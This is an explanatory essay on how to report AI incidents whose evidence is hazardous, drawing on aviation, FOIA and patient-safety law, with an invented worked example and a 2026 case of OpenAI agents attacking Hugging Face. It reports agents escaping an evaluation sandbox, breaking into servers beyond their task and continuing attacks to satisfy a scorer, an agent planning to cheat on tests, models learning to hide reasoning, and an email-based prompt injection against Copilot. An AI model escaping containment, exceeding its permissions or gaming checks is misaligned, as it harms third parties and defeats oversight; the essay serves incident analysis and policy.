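# Disclosing AI incidents when the evidence is dangerous to publish

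## What makes the evidence of an AI incident dangerous to publish?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists examples including a $25.6 million financial scam, help with planning explosives attacks, explicit deepfakes (fabricated images of real people) and the accidental deletion of all of a company's code. Companies, regulators and journalists report incidents so that others can learn from them and the public can hold somebody responsible. Readers believe a report mainly because of its evidence, which may be a log, a screenshot or a copy of the system's output.

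Some evidence of an AI incident is dangerous in itself. If a chatbot gave a user working instructions for making a toxin, for example, the best proof is the instructions. Publishing them would make them available to every reader, but if the company withholds them, the public has to take its word for what happened.

The conflict arises even in official incident reporting. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a common format for incident reports from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Seven of its 29 entries are mandatory, including "supporting material", which has an upload button. Steps for reproducing the incident are optional. For most incidents this is sensible, but when the supporting material is a working cyberattack, the person filling in the form has to decide how much of it to attach. The paper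 adds that sharing should respect privacy, intellectual property and security laws, but a law that forbids attaching a file doesn't help a reader judge the report without it.

### Facts, records and hazardous artifacts

Here, a fact is a statement about an incident that someone can make without showing the proof, such as the incident's date, cause or number of victims. A record is the log, transcript, image or file that proves the fact. Most records are harmless. A hazardous artifact is a record or object that could itself cause harm if released.

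AI incidents leave some records that other accidents don't. A transcript is the stored text of what a model was told, wrote and did in one run. It usually begins with the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to the model. If the model is running as an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself using tools such as a web browser, the transcript may include thousands of actions. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are closer to the machine itself than to a record of what it did, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

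Investigators badly want evidence such as an agent's chain of thought. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe an evaluation in which the chain of thought of one of OpenAI's agents clearly showed that it planned to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. Someone who saw only the finished work might have attributed the failure to incompetence. However, the same research showed that when developers penalise a model for reasoning about cheating, the model can learn to hide the behaviour. Public incident databases rarely contain such evidence, because contributions are voluntary and companies regard it as sensitive.

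The problem is more acute for near misses, which some definitions of "incident" exclude. The OECD reserves "incident" for events that led to harm and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm an "AI hazard". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that most policy definitions, including the one in the EU's AI Act, also require actual harm, while broader ones include events that might have caused it. Wei and Heim include near misses, as the wider safety literature does. A near miss has no injured party and often no outside witness. If a model tried to evade its developer's monitoring and failed, the transcript may be the only sign that anything happened, so withholding it matters more than it would after a public accident.

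### Five kinds of hazardous evidence

The dangerous evidence falls into five kinds, which do harm in different ways and for different lengths of time.

| Kind of evidence | How its release does harm | Does the danger fade? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack material, such as a working exploit or a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards | Other people can repeat the attack | Usually, once the maker fixes the flaw and users install the fix |
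| Dangerous scientific outputs, such as a synthesis route for a toxin | A reader gains an ability to harm that he lacked before | Hardly: nobody can patch chemistry |
| Illegal images, such as sexual images of children | Every new copy injures the person shown again, and sharing it may be a crime | No |
| Personal data, including private conversations and browsing histories | It exposes users, victims and bystanders | Rarely |
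| Model weights | Anyone can run or alter the model outside its maker's control | No: nobody can recall the copies |

One transcript can contain several of these. Ezell and colleagues mention an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, in which security testers used an email to extract a user's sensitive information without the user's knowledge. A full record of a real attack like this would contain both the method and the stolen data, and removing only one would still expose the victim or reveal the method. Removing names may not be enough to protect the victim. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had pseudonymised or pooled.

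The last column of the table matters most for policy, because many technologists' disclosure habits come from software security, where the danger usually fades. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and publishes once a fix exists or a deadline has passed. The rationale is that attackers may find the flaw anyway, while publication puts pressure on the maker and shows defenders what to repair. After the repair, the published details are much less useful to an attacker.

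Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether that reasoning carries over to AI research. They concluded that disclosing software flaws often favours defence, but that the same can't be assumed for AI. The balance depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would discover the knowledge independently. An adequate defence is normally possible for a software flaw but mostly not for a toxin recipe, since a countermeasure may not exist or may take years. Independent discovery can favour openness even when the harm is lasting, because if the people likely to misuse the knowledge already have it, secrecy only withholds it from everyone else. The framework is theoretical and concerns the publication of research, so applying it to incident evidence is an analogy, though a fairly close one.

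How dangerous some evidence is to publish depends on where the model runs. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards loses much of its usefulness to attackers if the model runs on the company's own servers and the company blocks the prompt. If the weights are already public, the same prompt keeps working on every copy whose holder neglects or refuses to update it. An assessment of attack material therefore has to cover who can apply a fix, as well as whether one exists.

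### Data, ideas and attention

The facts of an incident, and not only its records, can be dangerous to publish. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguishes several forms in which information spreads, each with its own risks, and three of them bear directly on incident reports.

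A data hazard comes from specific, detailed information. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. In an AI incident, the dangerous information is the exploit code, the synthesis route in a transcript, or the model weights. Redaction works reasonably well here because an editor can identify the dangerous passages and remove them before publication.

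An idea hazard does not depend on detail. A capable person may need only the general idea, and sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to start others working on it, as Bostrom says of the nuclear bomb. For example, the sentence "an AI agent broke into a company's network without human help" contains no code and would pass any redaction. It is a fact in the sense given above, but it still carries some hazard because a would-be attacker can learn from it that the effort is worth making.

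Information that is already public can still create an attention hazard. An adversary has many possible ways of doing harm to search through, and pointing out the most potent ones shortens that search. An incident report would do this if it named the pathogen that a model helped with most effectively, even if every paper it cited were public. Saying only "a biological agent" would shorten the search far less.

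How much weight the second and third kinds deserve depends partly on who already knows about the incident. After many incidents, the attacker already knows what happened, and the victim may too. The argument for restraint is stronger for a near miss inside a laboratory, where no outsider yet knows what the model managed to do. But if idea hazard were enough to justify silence, nobody could report a serious AI incident, since every such report reveals that the thing can happen. Bostrom's catalogue of the ways information can harm doesn't settle these questions, because it expressly leaves aside how common or serious those harms are and how they compare with the benefits of knowing.

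He also warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a memoir he calls rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. The lesson for a company that has had an incident seems to be that a short, plain account may attract less unwanted attention than an obvious omission.

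His typology also includes evocation hazard, the risk that a vivid description will stir states of mind that a dry account of the same event would not. A chatbot's conversation with a suicidal user is an obvious candidate. The public can learn from a summary that the system encouraged self-harm without reading the words it used.

### What the public needs, and who needs more

Whether withholding a record costs the public anything depends on what the public needed from it. The proposals for incident reporting overlap a good deal. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, has drawn up standard components for a mandatory report, which Sidhu and colleagues summarise as the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the context. Put together with the OECD's criteria, they come down to seven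 questions:

1. What happened, and when?
2. Who was harmed, and how many people?
3. Which system was involved, in which version, and who built and ran it?
4. Why did it happen?
5. How severe was it?
6. What did the developer or operator do about it?
7. Can it happen again?

A company can often answer the first three questions, the fifth and the sixth without revealing anything dangerous, though it may be unsure of the answers. Sidhu and colleagues propose that reporters mark each entry as known, estimated or unknown, which would be an easy way to reduce false precision.

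The fourth question is harder. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected that several changes had combined to produce a problem none had produced alone. If the cause is not obvious to a developer with all the records, an outsider with only a press release has little chance of checking the explanation. The seventh question depends on the fourth, and the OECD's format has no separate entry for it. The closest entries are the actions taken and the optional steps to reproduce the incident. Those steps would provide the best answer, but they would also be the most useful information for an attacker.

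Some readers need more than the seven answers. Victims need to know what the system did to them, and which of their data went where, so they can protect themselves or seek redress. Defenders of other networks need indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as an address or a file's fingerprint, that let them spot the same attack. Other developers need enough detail about the cause to look for the same fault in their own models. A regulator may need the whole record to check the company's account. Researchers need comparable detail across many incidents, because they can rarely see a pattern in just one.

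Ezell and colleagues build this difference into their proposal, with one list of what a report should include and another of what developers should retain and give investigators on request. Giving readers different amounts of detail according to their need and trustworthiness is called tiered access. In related work, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) also call for "transparent and tiered disclosure" of AI risk assessments in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*.

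The readers' interests also conflict. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine industries and concluded that systems built for both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. People report their own mistakes more freely when they won't be fined, but a victim may want them to be fined. So a confidential report that serves other developers well may do nothing for the injured party or the public.

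### Five reasons for withholding, often confused

Companies seldom have to explain why they withhold information about an AI incident. *Whose Risks Count?*, a 2026 study of 1,901 incidents and the risks companies disclosed in securities filings, points out that AI developers and operators are not required to report incidents publicly. When they do explain why they withheld something, they usually give one of five reasons.

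The first reason to withhold evidence is safety, because publishing it would help somebody hurt other people. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues, in a survey of the subject on the Effective Altruism Forum, single out active security or misuse threats that nobody has yet fixed. The second is privacy, since publishing a private conversation may be no use to an attacker and still ruin the person who had it. The third is law. A statute or court order may forbid publication outright, as with images of child abuse. A company's lawyers may also advise silence because publication would invite a lawsuit, though that is a concern about liability rather than a legal prohibition. The last two are trade secrets, which a competitor would profit from, and embarrassment to the company.

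The term "information hazard" can blur the difference between safety reasons and commercial reasons for withholding evidence. Bostrom's typology includes an "intellectual property hazard" and an "embarrassment hazard", and he remarks that embarrassments can cost firms billions of dollars. By his definition, a company could truthfully say that a transcript poses an information hazard and mean only that it would damage the company's brand. The reason for withholding evidence is safety or privacy if its release would hurt third parties, but not if it would hurt only the company, however the company describes it.

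In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to the company's statement, which Ezell and colleagues cite, someone had changed the system prompt to direct a specific response on a political topic. Publishing a political instruction like this gives hardly anyone the means to hurt others, so a developer that withheld it would have to rely on commercial reasons.

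Those reasons have some merit. In a 2020 passage reproduced by Stein-Perlman and colleagues, Miles Brundage and others observe that the organisation that shares an incident bears the downsides, while everyone gets the benefits. Without some protection, companies will report less. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee, which found evidence that publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings stifled dissent and seemed to lower the quality of debate. Engineers may likewise write less candid post-mortems if they expect their words to be made public. This is a fair argument for keeping some internal discussion confidential, but not for withholding the date of the incident, the number of people harmed or the name of the system.

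In many cases, a developer has both a safety reason and a reputational reason to withhold the same evidence. An unfixed flaw in a popular assistant endangers users and embarrasses its maker, and on the day it is discovered, outsiders can't tell which of these explains why the report is short. Once users have installed the fix, most of the safety reason is gone, but the embarrassment may be just as strong.

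## How can facts be separated from the records that prove them?

A company that can't safely publish a transcript can often still publish the facts it proves. Three areas of US law make a similar split. Air-crash investigators keep cockpit audio secret but publish the relevant parts of a written transcript. Government agencies delete the sensitive parts of a document and release the rest. Hospitals may keep their analysis of a medical error confidential, but this protection doesn't cover the patient's original records. These rules address difficulties that also arise after an AI incident.

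### Cockpit recordings

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes in the United States. Under section 1114 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, most of its records are available to anyone who asks, but the Board may not publish cockpit audio. It must still publish any part of the transcript that it considers relevant to the accident. It must do so at the public hearing if it holds one, and otherwise when it places most of the other factual reports in the docket, the public file of evidence on an accident. For cockpit video, the Board publishes relevant still images or a written description. Before it releases an image, it must protect information that readily identifies anyone, including the dead.

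This arrangement leaves the airline little room to hide anything, because the Board decides what is relevant and the statute fixes when the transcript comes out. The Board may also refer to a recording at any time in a safety recommendation, so keeping the audio secret need not delay a warning. The Board can publish facts from a recording quickly. After a Boeing 767 cargo plane left the runway in Miami on 6 September 2026, the NTSB (2026) issued a written update within three days, with preliminary information from the plane's voice and data recorders.

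The Board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, says the audio is kept secret to protect privacy and the integrity of investigations, and out of respect for victims and their families. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, Congress added the ban in 1982 and restated it in 1990. Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026) traces the ban to the 1988 crash of Delta flight 1141, but that crash can at most have influenced the later version. The flight's crew had joked about flight attendants' dating habits shortly before take-off, and the release of the audio embarrassed the pilots and the airline. Embarrassment is not a ground for secrecy under the statute, and the Board must include an embarrassing remark in the published transcript if it considers the remark relevant.

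Commercial secrets get weaker protection than the audio. The Board may disclose information related to a trade secret to the public to protect health and safety. It must first notify the people concerned and let them comment, unless the delay would be dangerous. Under a rule like this, an AI developer would find it hard to withhold a system prompt as a trade secret if the prompt had caused the harm.

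The secrecy of the audio extends to the courts. The U.S. Code's *Discovery and use of cockpit and surface vehicle recordings and transcripts* generally bars people in a lawsuit from using discovery, the process for obtaining evidence from others, to get the unpublished parts of a transcript. If a judge admits a recording as evidence, the law requires the court to seal it so that nobody can use it for anything else. Injured people can therefore sometimes get the record, but under restrictions that the public version doesn't need.

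### Partial release and the Vaughn index

The Freedom of Information Act, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, lets anyone request records from federal agencies. Its nine exemptions cover matters such as classified information, trade secrets, personal privacy and law-enforcement records whose release could endanger someone's life. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency still has to release "any reasonably segregable portion", meaning whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt material.

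The agency must also mark on the released page how much it deleted and which exemption it relied on, at the place of the deletion if technically feasible. The Department of Justice's *Segregating and Marking Documents for Release* tells agencies to black out text instead of whiting it out, because a reader may not be able to see how much is missing from a white space. When an agency refuses a request, it must make a reasonable effort to estimate how much material it is withholding.

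Since Congress amended the Freedom of Information Act in 2016, an agency that withholds a passage under an exemption must also reasonably foresee that releasing it would harm an interest the exemption protects, unless another law forbids the release. FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard* explains that this requires a specific inquiry into what harm would follow. The same test would be useful for AI incidents. A company would have to say, for example, that page 14 of a transcript contains instructions an untrained reader could follow, rather than that the transcript contains dangerous material. It would also have to explain why it is withholding any other pages.

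These duties would be easy to evade if nobody could check the agency's description of what it had withheld. Judge Wilkey and two colleagues on a federal appeals court faced that problem in *Robert G. Vaughn, Appellant, v. Bernard Rosen* (1973). Vaughn, a law professor, had asked the Civil Service Commission for its evaluations of how other agencies managed their staff. The Commission refused to release any, citing three exemptions. Its only evidence about their contents was a sworn statement in which an official gave his opinion that the documents were exempt but did not describe them.

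Wilkey pointed out that Vaughn could hardly argue with this, since he had never seen the documents. A judge could read them in private, but they seemed to run to many hundreds of pages, and nobody who wanted them released could help. The agency lost very little by refusing, because if it claimed that everything was exempt, the court had to find the parts that weren't.

The court's remedy is now called a Vaughn index. The agency divides the documents into manageable parts, lists them, and gives a detailed reason for each part it wants to withhold. Wilkey thought that an agency could ordinarily do this without revealing the secret. He also called it "preposterous" that all the information could be equally exempt on all the grounds claimed. AI companies may make the same mistake by citing safety, privacy and trade secrets together for a whole set of logs when each reason applies to only a few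 pages.

However, a Vaughn index is effective largely because a court can enforce it. The agency has to prove that it may withhold the material, and it can lose if the index is vague. The Department of Justice's guide to litigation under the Act describes a 2011 case, *McGehee v. DOJ*, in which a judge refused to rule fully for the FBI because its index gave no specific information about missing pages and numerous redactions. The guide also shows that agencies benefit from courts' trust, since courts presume that an agency's sworn declarations are in good faith and often defer to its predictions of harm, especially in national security cases.

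The ruling doesn't require agencies to prepare an index outside a lawsuit, according to FOIA Wiki's *Vaughn Indices*. In one case summarised by the Department of Justice, a court found an index unnecessary because a judge had already reviewed the records privately. The Act covers federal agencies, not private AI companies, so if a company publishes an index voluntarily, no judge tests the entries. The index still helps, because a specific claim is easier to disprove later than a general one.

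### Patient-safety analysis

The rule for hospitals is almost the reverse of the cockpit rule, because it protects the analysis of an error but not the original record. Under a 2005 law in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, a hospital can send information about its errors to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that analyses it. The law calls the protected material "patient safety work product", which includes root-cause analyses of why something went wrong. With narrow exceptions, nobody can subpoena this material, obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act or use it in a disciplinary case against the hospital. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses an identifiable version faces a penalty of up to $10,000 for each act.

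The protection is meant to encourage candid reports, but it doesn't cover the patient's medical record, the bills or any other original record. It also excludes information that exists separately from the safety reporting system, and a hospital can't make such information secret by sending a copy to a patient safety organisation. The government noted in the Federal Register's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (2008) that the original records remain available in most instances, so hospitals can still meet their other reporting duties.

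Some hospitals and other healthcare providers abused the privilege anyway. Gregory's *Providers can't use Patient Safety Act to prevent patient access to data* describes guidance that the Department of Health and Human Services issued in 2016. Some providers had put legally required records in the protected system and then claimed that they were confidential. The department accused others of copying patient records into safety reports and destroying the originals. An AI company with a similar privilege would also be tempted to put its logs into a confidential post-mortem and treat the whole file as analysis, so the privilege would have to exclude the logs explicitly and require the company to keep them.

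Protecting the analysis can keep people from learning why the incident happened, even when nobody abuses the protection, because the analysis is often the best explanation. The 2005 law reduces this problem by allowing the release of analysis that doesn't identify anyone. It also requires the government to publish statistics on trends and patterns in healthcare errors. This works less well for AI because there are thousands of hospitals but only a few companies with the most advanced models, so a description of a fault could identify the company even with its name removed.

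### A method for AI incidents

A company can combine these rules into a method for writing an incident report. None of the three laws prescribes it in this form, but most of its steps have a counterpart in at least one of them.

1. **List the facts.** Write each one as a plain statement that could turn out to be false. The seven questions that the public needs answered are a good starting point.
2. **Match each fact to its record.** If no record supports a statement, mark it as estimated or unknown.
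3. **Name the harm of releasing the record.** Say who could do what to whom. If the only person worse off would be the company, the reason is commercial.
4. **Choose the least revealing form that still supports the fact.** The usual choices are a count, a severity grade, a paraphrase and an excerpt.
5. **State what you withheld and why.** Give the type of material, the amount and a separate reason for each part.

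An editor who starts with the facts of an incident notices when one is missing. If he instead starts with a transcript and deletes the dangerous parts, he will publish whatever is left, which may not include the date, the cause or the number of victims.

The fourth step involves the most judgement. A count shows how often something happened and reveals almost nothing about its content. A severity grade shows how bad it was, but means little unless the company publishes the definition of each grade and says who assigned it. A paraphrase can explain what happened and why. Only an excerpt lets readers judge the wording themselves, so it is worth the added risk when the wording is the issue, such as when a chatbot has insulted or manipulated someone.

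"Some users received dangerous advice" is shorter and less revealing than a count, but readers can't learn the scale of the incident from it. The company should choose it only if publishing the number would do harm, which is seldom the case.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a company discovers that its chatbot has been giving dangerous advice about toxic substances. It searches about 2 million conversations from 3 to 21 March and finds 40 that contain such advice. Two outside chemists examine the 40 answers and judge six of them usable, which the company defines as complete and accurate enough for an untrained reader to follow. Of the rest, 25 are incomplete and nine are wrong.

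The company could report the incident as follows:

| Fact and form | Published sentence | Withheld record | Confidential version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale (count) | "From 3 to 21 March the chatbot gave dangerous advice about toxic substances in at least 40 of about 2 million conversations." | The 40 transcripts | For the regulator: a dated list of the 40 conversations, and how the company searched for them |
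| Severity (grade) | "Two outside chemists judged six of the 40 answers complete and accurate enough for an untrained reader to follow." | The six usable answers and the chemists' notes on all 40 | For government specialists: the six transcripts and the notes, to read on a secure system |
| Cause (paraphrase) | "An update on 3 March switched off a safety check in some conversations. The company restored the check on 21 March." | The software change log and the users' prompts | For the regulator: the full log. For other developers: a description of the fault without the prompts |
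| Behaviour (excerpt) | "In 11 of the 40 conversations the model warned the user, for example 'This could seriously injure someone', and then answered anyway." | The rest of those 11 transcripts | For safety researchers: the 11 warnings, without the advice |
| People (count) | "The 40 conversations came from 31 accounts. Four of these accounts received the six usable answers." | The account details | For the police, where the law allows: the identities of the four account holders |
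| Outcome (paraphrase) | "The company knows of no injury, but nine of the 31 account holders have not replied to its messages." | The correspondence with users | For the regulator: a summary of the replies, with names removed |

A short statement of what was withheld and why would complete the public version. It might read: "The company has withheld all 40 transcripts, about 340 pages, apart from one sentence. It withheld the six usable answers because readers could follow them, and the other 34 because readers might combine them. It withheld account details and correspondence to protect users' privacy, and the prompts because they might work on other models. It withheld the change log for commercial reasons." Admitting the commercial reasons is uncomfortable for the company, but it makes the other explanations more credible.

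The chemists' notes are more dangerous than most of the transcripts. Someone who had all 40 answers wouldn't know which six to trust without the notes, which might also include corrections to the nine wrong answers. A company that considers only its model's output hazardous could easily publish the notes as an appendix to show how careful the grading was.

The public version answers most of the seven questions but doesn't prove the answers. Readers have to trust the company about the 40 conversations and the chemists about the six usable answers. "At least 40" is more accurate than "40" because the search may have missed some conversations.

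### Harmless facts that reveal a secret in combination

A company that checks every sentence separately can still publish a secret. In the worked example, it might release the 25 incomplete answers because nobody could follow any one of them. But if the answers have different gaps, a patient reader could fill the gap in one with a passage from another.

Personal details combine in the same way. Suppose the company reports in April that four accounts received usable answers, then in May corrects the number to five and adds Iceland to its list of affected countries. Neither the number nor the list is sensitive, but anyone who compares the two reports can guess that the fifth account is in Iceland. If an Icelandic newspaper has reported that the police questioned a student about a chatbot, the reader may be able to identify the account holder.

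Even the label on a redaction can reveal sensitive information. An agency that deletes a passage to protect an investigation normally has to mark the deletion with the relevant exemption, but the Department of Justice allows it to omit the label if the label would interfere with the investigation when read together with the released text. For example, a label referring to law enforcement next to a company's name could reveal to the company that it is under investigation. The department expects such cases to be rare, so this exception wouldn't justify an AI company routinely leaving deletions unmarked.

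To catch these problems, the company has to compare each new statement with everything already public, including its own earlier reports and the press. It can also ask a relevant expert to try to work out the secret from the draft. If the expert succeeds, the company can publish a range instead of a number, or a continent instead of a country. These changes make the report less useful, so the company should make them only where it has found a plausible way to work out the secret. Almost any fact might help reveal a secret when combined with others, and a company that withheld facts for that reason alone would publish almost nothing.

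In May 2026 the NTSB discovered that a single image it had published contained much of the record it meant to withhold. UPS flight 2976 had crashed on take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, in November 2025, killing 15 people. Skores (2026) reports in *A PDF let the internet hear the final words in the cockpit* that the Board opened its docket on the crash during a two-day hearing. The docket included a written transcript of the cockpit audio, as the law requires, and a spectrogram, which is a picture of the audio's frequencies. Investigators had made spectrograms to try to identify a ringing sound on the recording.

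Scott Manley, an engineer and YouTuber, wrote online that the picture might contain enough information to rebuild the sound. Some of his followers tried. Michigan Public interviewed one of them, John McElhone, who said he knew nothing about audio but had rebuilt the sound in about ten minutes with AI coding tools. He didn't publish the result, but others published theirs. The clip that Skores describes covered the last 30 seconds of the flight and had background noise and echoes. In its *Docket Status* notice, the NTSB confirmed that people had reconstructed "approximations" of cockpit audio from its images.

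The Board had published such material for years, and a spokesperson told Skores that "nobody was aware that you can recreate audio from a picture." McElhone said the AI had only used existing tools, and a person could have written the code by hand, though much more slowly. So the picture had never been entirely safe, but AI made the reconstruction quick enough for an amateur to try. An AI company faces the same risk if it publishes a chart or numbers calculated from a transcript. It should check whether a reader could reverse the calculation, and check again when better tools appear, though by then other people may have copies.

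After an error of this kind, the public can also lose access to many other records. The Board responded by temporarily closing the dockets of all its investigations, which number in the thousands, and on 30 May it still had 41 under review. A company that discovers such a mistake may likewise withhold far more than it needs to.

### Facts that are hazardous by themselves

Removing the record doesn't always make a fact safe to state, although the method assumes it does. In the worked example, naming the substance in the six usable answers would be an attention hazard, in Bostrom's sense, even without the instructions. The published sentences therefore refer only to "toxic substances". The public loses little, because the substance's name doesn't affect how many people were at risk or how the company responded.

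Making a fact less specific doesn't help if its existence is the secret. The Freedom of Information Act covers a few such cases. For example, if a criminal suspect doesn't know that he is under investigation, and revealing that the records exist could reasonably be expected to interfere with the case, the agency may treat the records as outside the Act, but only while those circumstances last. It must also report publicly each year how many requests it denied under these provisions.

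If even a vague description of an AI incident would be dangerous, the company could tell the regulator immediately, say nothing in public, and include the incident in an annual count of those it has kept secret. The count would show whether secrecy, which is supposed to be a rare exception, had become routine. With only one or two such incidents a year, though, even the count might lead people to guess what had happened, and the company would have to combine several years' figures or pool them with other companies'.

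The harder question is who should decide that a fact is too dangerous to state. The company knows the most about the incident but also gains the most from silence. Agencies must describe a specific, foreseeable harm to justify withholding a document. If the company had to describe such a harm to a regulator before withholding a fact, it would at least need a better reason than the sensitivity of the subject.

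### Summaries that mislead

A summary can mislead even when every word is accurate. The company in the worked example could truthfully announce that 85% of the dangerous answers were unusable, or that the problem affected 0.002% of conversations. It could also truthfully say that its chatbot had given six sets of instructions that an untrained person could follow. The published sentences are less likely to mislead because they give the raw numbers, from which readers can calculate either percentage, and define "usable".

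Excerpts are at least as easy to abuse. The sentence about the model's warnings ends with the words "and then answered anyway". Without those words, the sentence would still be true, but it would make the model look careful. Even the full sentence leaves readers to work out that the model gave no warning in the other 29 conversations. An excerpt seems to let readers see the evidence for themselves, although the company has chosen which part they see.

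A written version can also mislead unintentionally. Manley, a pilot himself, told Michigan Public that the crew of flight 2976 sounded much calmer in the reconstructed audio than they had seemed in the transcript, and that this made them seem more professional. He still thought the NTSB shouldn't have published the images. This is one listener's impression, but it suggests that the official transcript left out something that mattered to the pilots' reputation. A paraphrase of a chatbot's conversation with a distressed user could similarly leave out how insistently the chatbot pressed its advice or how often the user asked it to stop.

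A company can lower this risk by writing down its grading criteria before anyone grades the transcripts, and by publishing the facts that count against it as prominently as those in its favour. But readers still could not spot an omission because, as Wilkey explained in Vaughn's case, only the side that holds the documents can say with confidence what is in them. To find out whether a summary is fair, someone independent of the company has to compare it with the transcripts.

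## How much technical detail should a report on an AI-run cyberattack give?

The most dangerous part of a report on a cyberattack is often the explanation of how the attackers got in. Engineers need it to check whether their own networks are open to the same attack, and anyone who wants to repeat the attack needs it too. In the summer of 2026, the victim of one attack and the company that had built and run the AI agents responsible each had to decide how much to publish about it. They made different choices, and their accounts left different gaps.

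### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It ran the models as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept them off the internet, and left some safeguards off to measure their full abilities. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, agents reached the public internet on 8 July and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Although nobody had told them to attack the company, they ran code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

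Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to a summary that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents had been sharing tips on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Those two figures come from METR and Redwood Research, outside groups that OpenAI allowed to investigate.

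The public learned all this in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI agent had broken in and taken credentials; the company didn't know which model had driven it |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models had carried out the attack |
| 27 July | Hugging Face | A technical timeline with examples of the agents' commands |
| 28 and 29 July | OpenAI | The name of the software through which the agents got out, their use of four accounts on other services, and the names of the outside reviewers |
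| 5 August | OpenAI | A talk at the Black Hat security conference, with a chronology and some of the agents' messages |
| 26 August | OpenAI | The technical report, and a companion post with excerpts from the agents' messages and reasoning |

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days after the attack ended. The company named the part of its system that the attacker had entered through, advised users to replace their access tokens, and said it was still checking whether the attacker had reached customers' data. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a post on a personal blog, Dubach considers this the right level of certainty for a first notice.

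When OpenAI (2026) took responsibility on 21 July, it outlined the attack but didn't name the flawed software, whose maker was still working on a fix. Fortune (2026) reported three days later that other AI executives wanted to know much more. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

### Two accounts of the same attack

Hugging Face had logs of what the agents did on its machines, while OpenAI had the agents' prompts, their messages to each other and their chains of thought. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the first disclosure, from Hugging Face, "the victim's view" and credits OpenAI with supplying the part that Hugging Face couldn't.

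Hugging Face inferred from its logs that the agents had come to steal the test solutions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the companion post of 26 August, explains that most of them already had the answers by then. They worried that the test's automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answers, so many kept attacking to satisfy it. Hugging Face couldn't have learned this from thousands of logged commands, because an agent would search the same places whether it was stealing answers or studying the scorer. Any comparison of the two companies' openness has to allow for what each could publish.

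Hugging Face's main account is Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the timeline of 27 July.

| Item | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Printed representative commands | No code excerpts; explained the steps in prose |
| Log evidence | Evidence from its own systems, and a count of recovered actions | A table of nearly 70 events, timed to the minute |
| Flaws | Described the two routes into its own systems | Described several flaws and gave catalogue numbers for two |
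| Agents' messages | On OpenAI's systems, not its own | One short real message and one invented example in the report; seven messages and about 15 excerpts of reasoning in the companion post |
| Task prompt | Held by OpenAI | Omitted |
| Other affected firms | At first called one firm a "third-party provider" | Named JFrog and Modal, but called another firm "Organization 1" |

Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, judged OpenAI's report notably less technical than Hugging Face's. It is less technical in form, but its text names the components involved and explains how the agents combined them in enough detail for a specialist to follow. She also criticised the lack of the agents' messages. OpenAI published some the same day in the companion post, so anyone who read only the 37-page report would have missed them.

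### What explains each omission

Safety could explain why OpenAI printed no code. The flaws that Hugging Face described were in its own service, and it had closed the route in before its first disclosure. Printing a command that exploited this route gave attackers little they could use against Hugging Face, though other companies may have made similar mistakes. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes several of the printed lines. In these lines, placeholders replace a network address and the payload, the part that carries out the attack. Presumably Hugging Face removed both, but the lines still show defenders what kind of command to look for.

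OpenAI's agents had escaped through Artifactory, JFrog's product for storing software packages. Other organisations run their own copies, which stay vulnerable until somebody updates them. Working code would therefore have been more dangerous in OpenAI's report than in Hugging Face's. This doesn't explain why OpenAI also left out the commands that Hugging Face had published a month earlier, but there was little need to repeat them.

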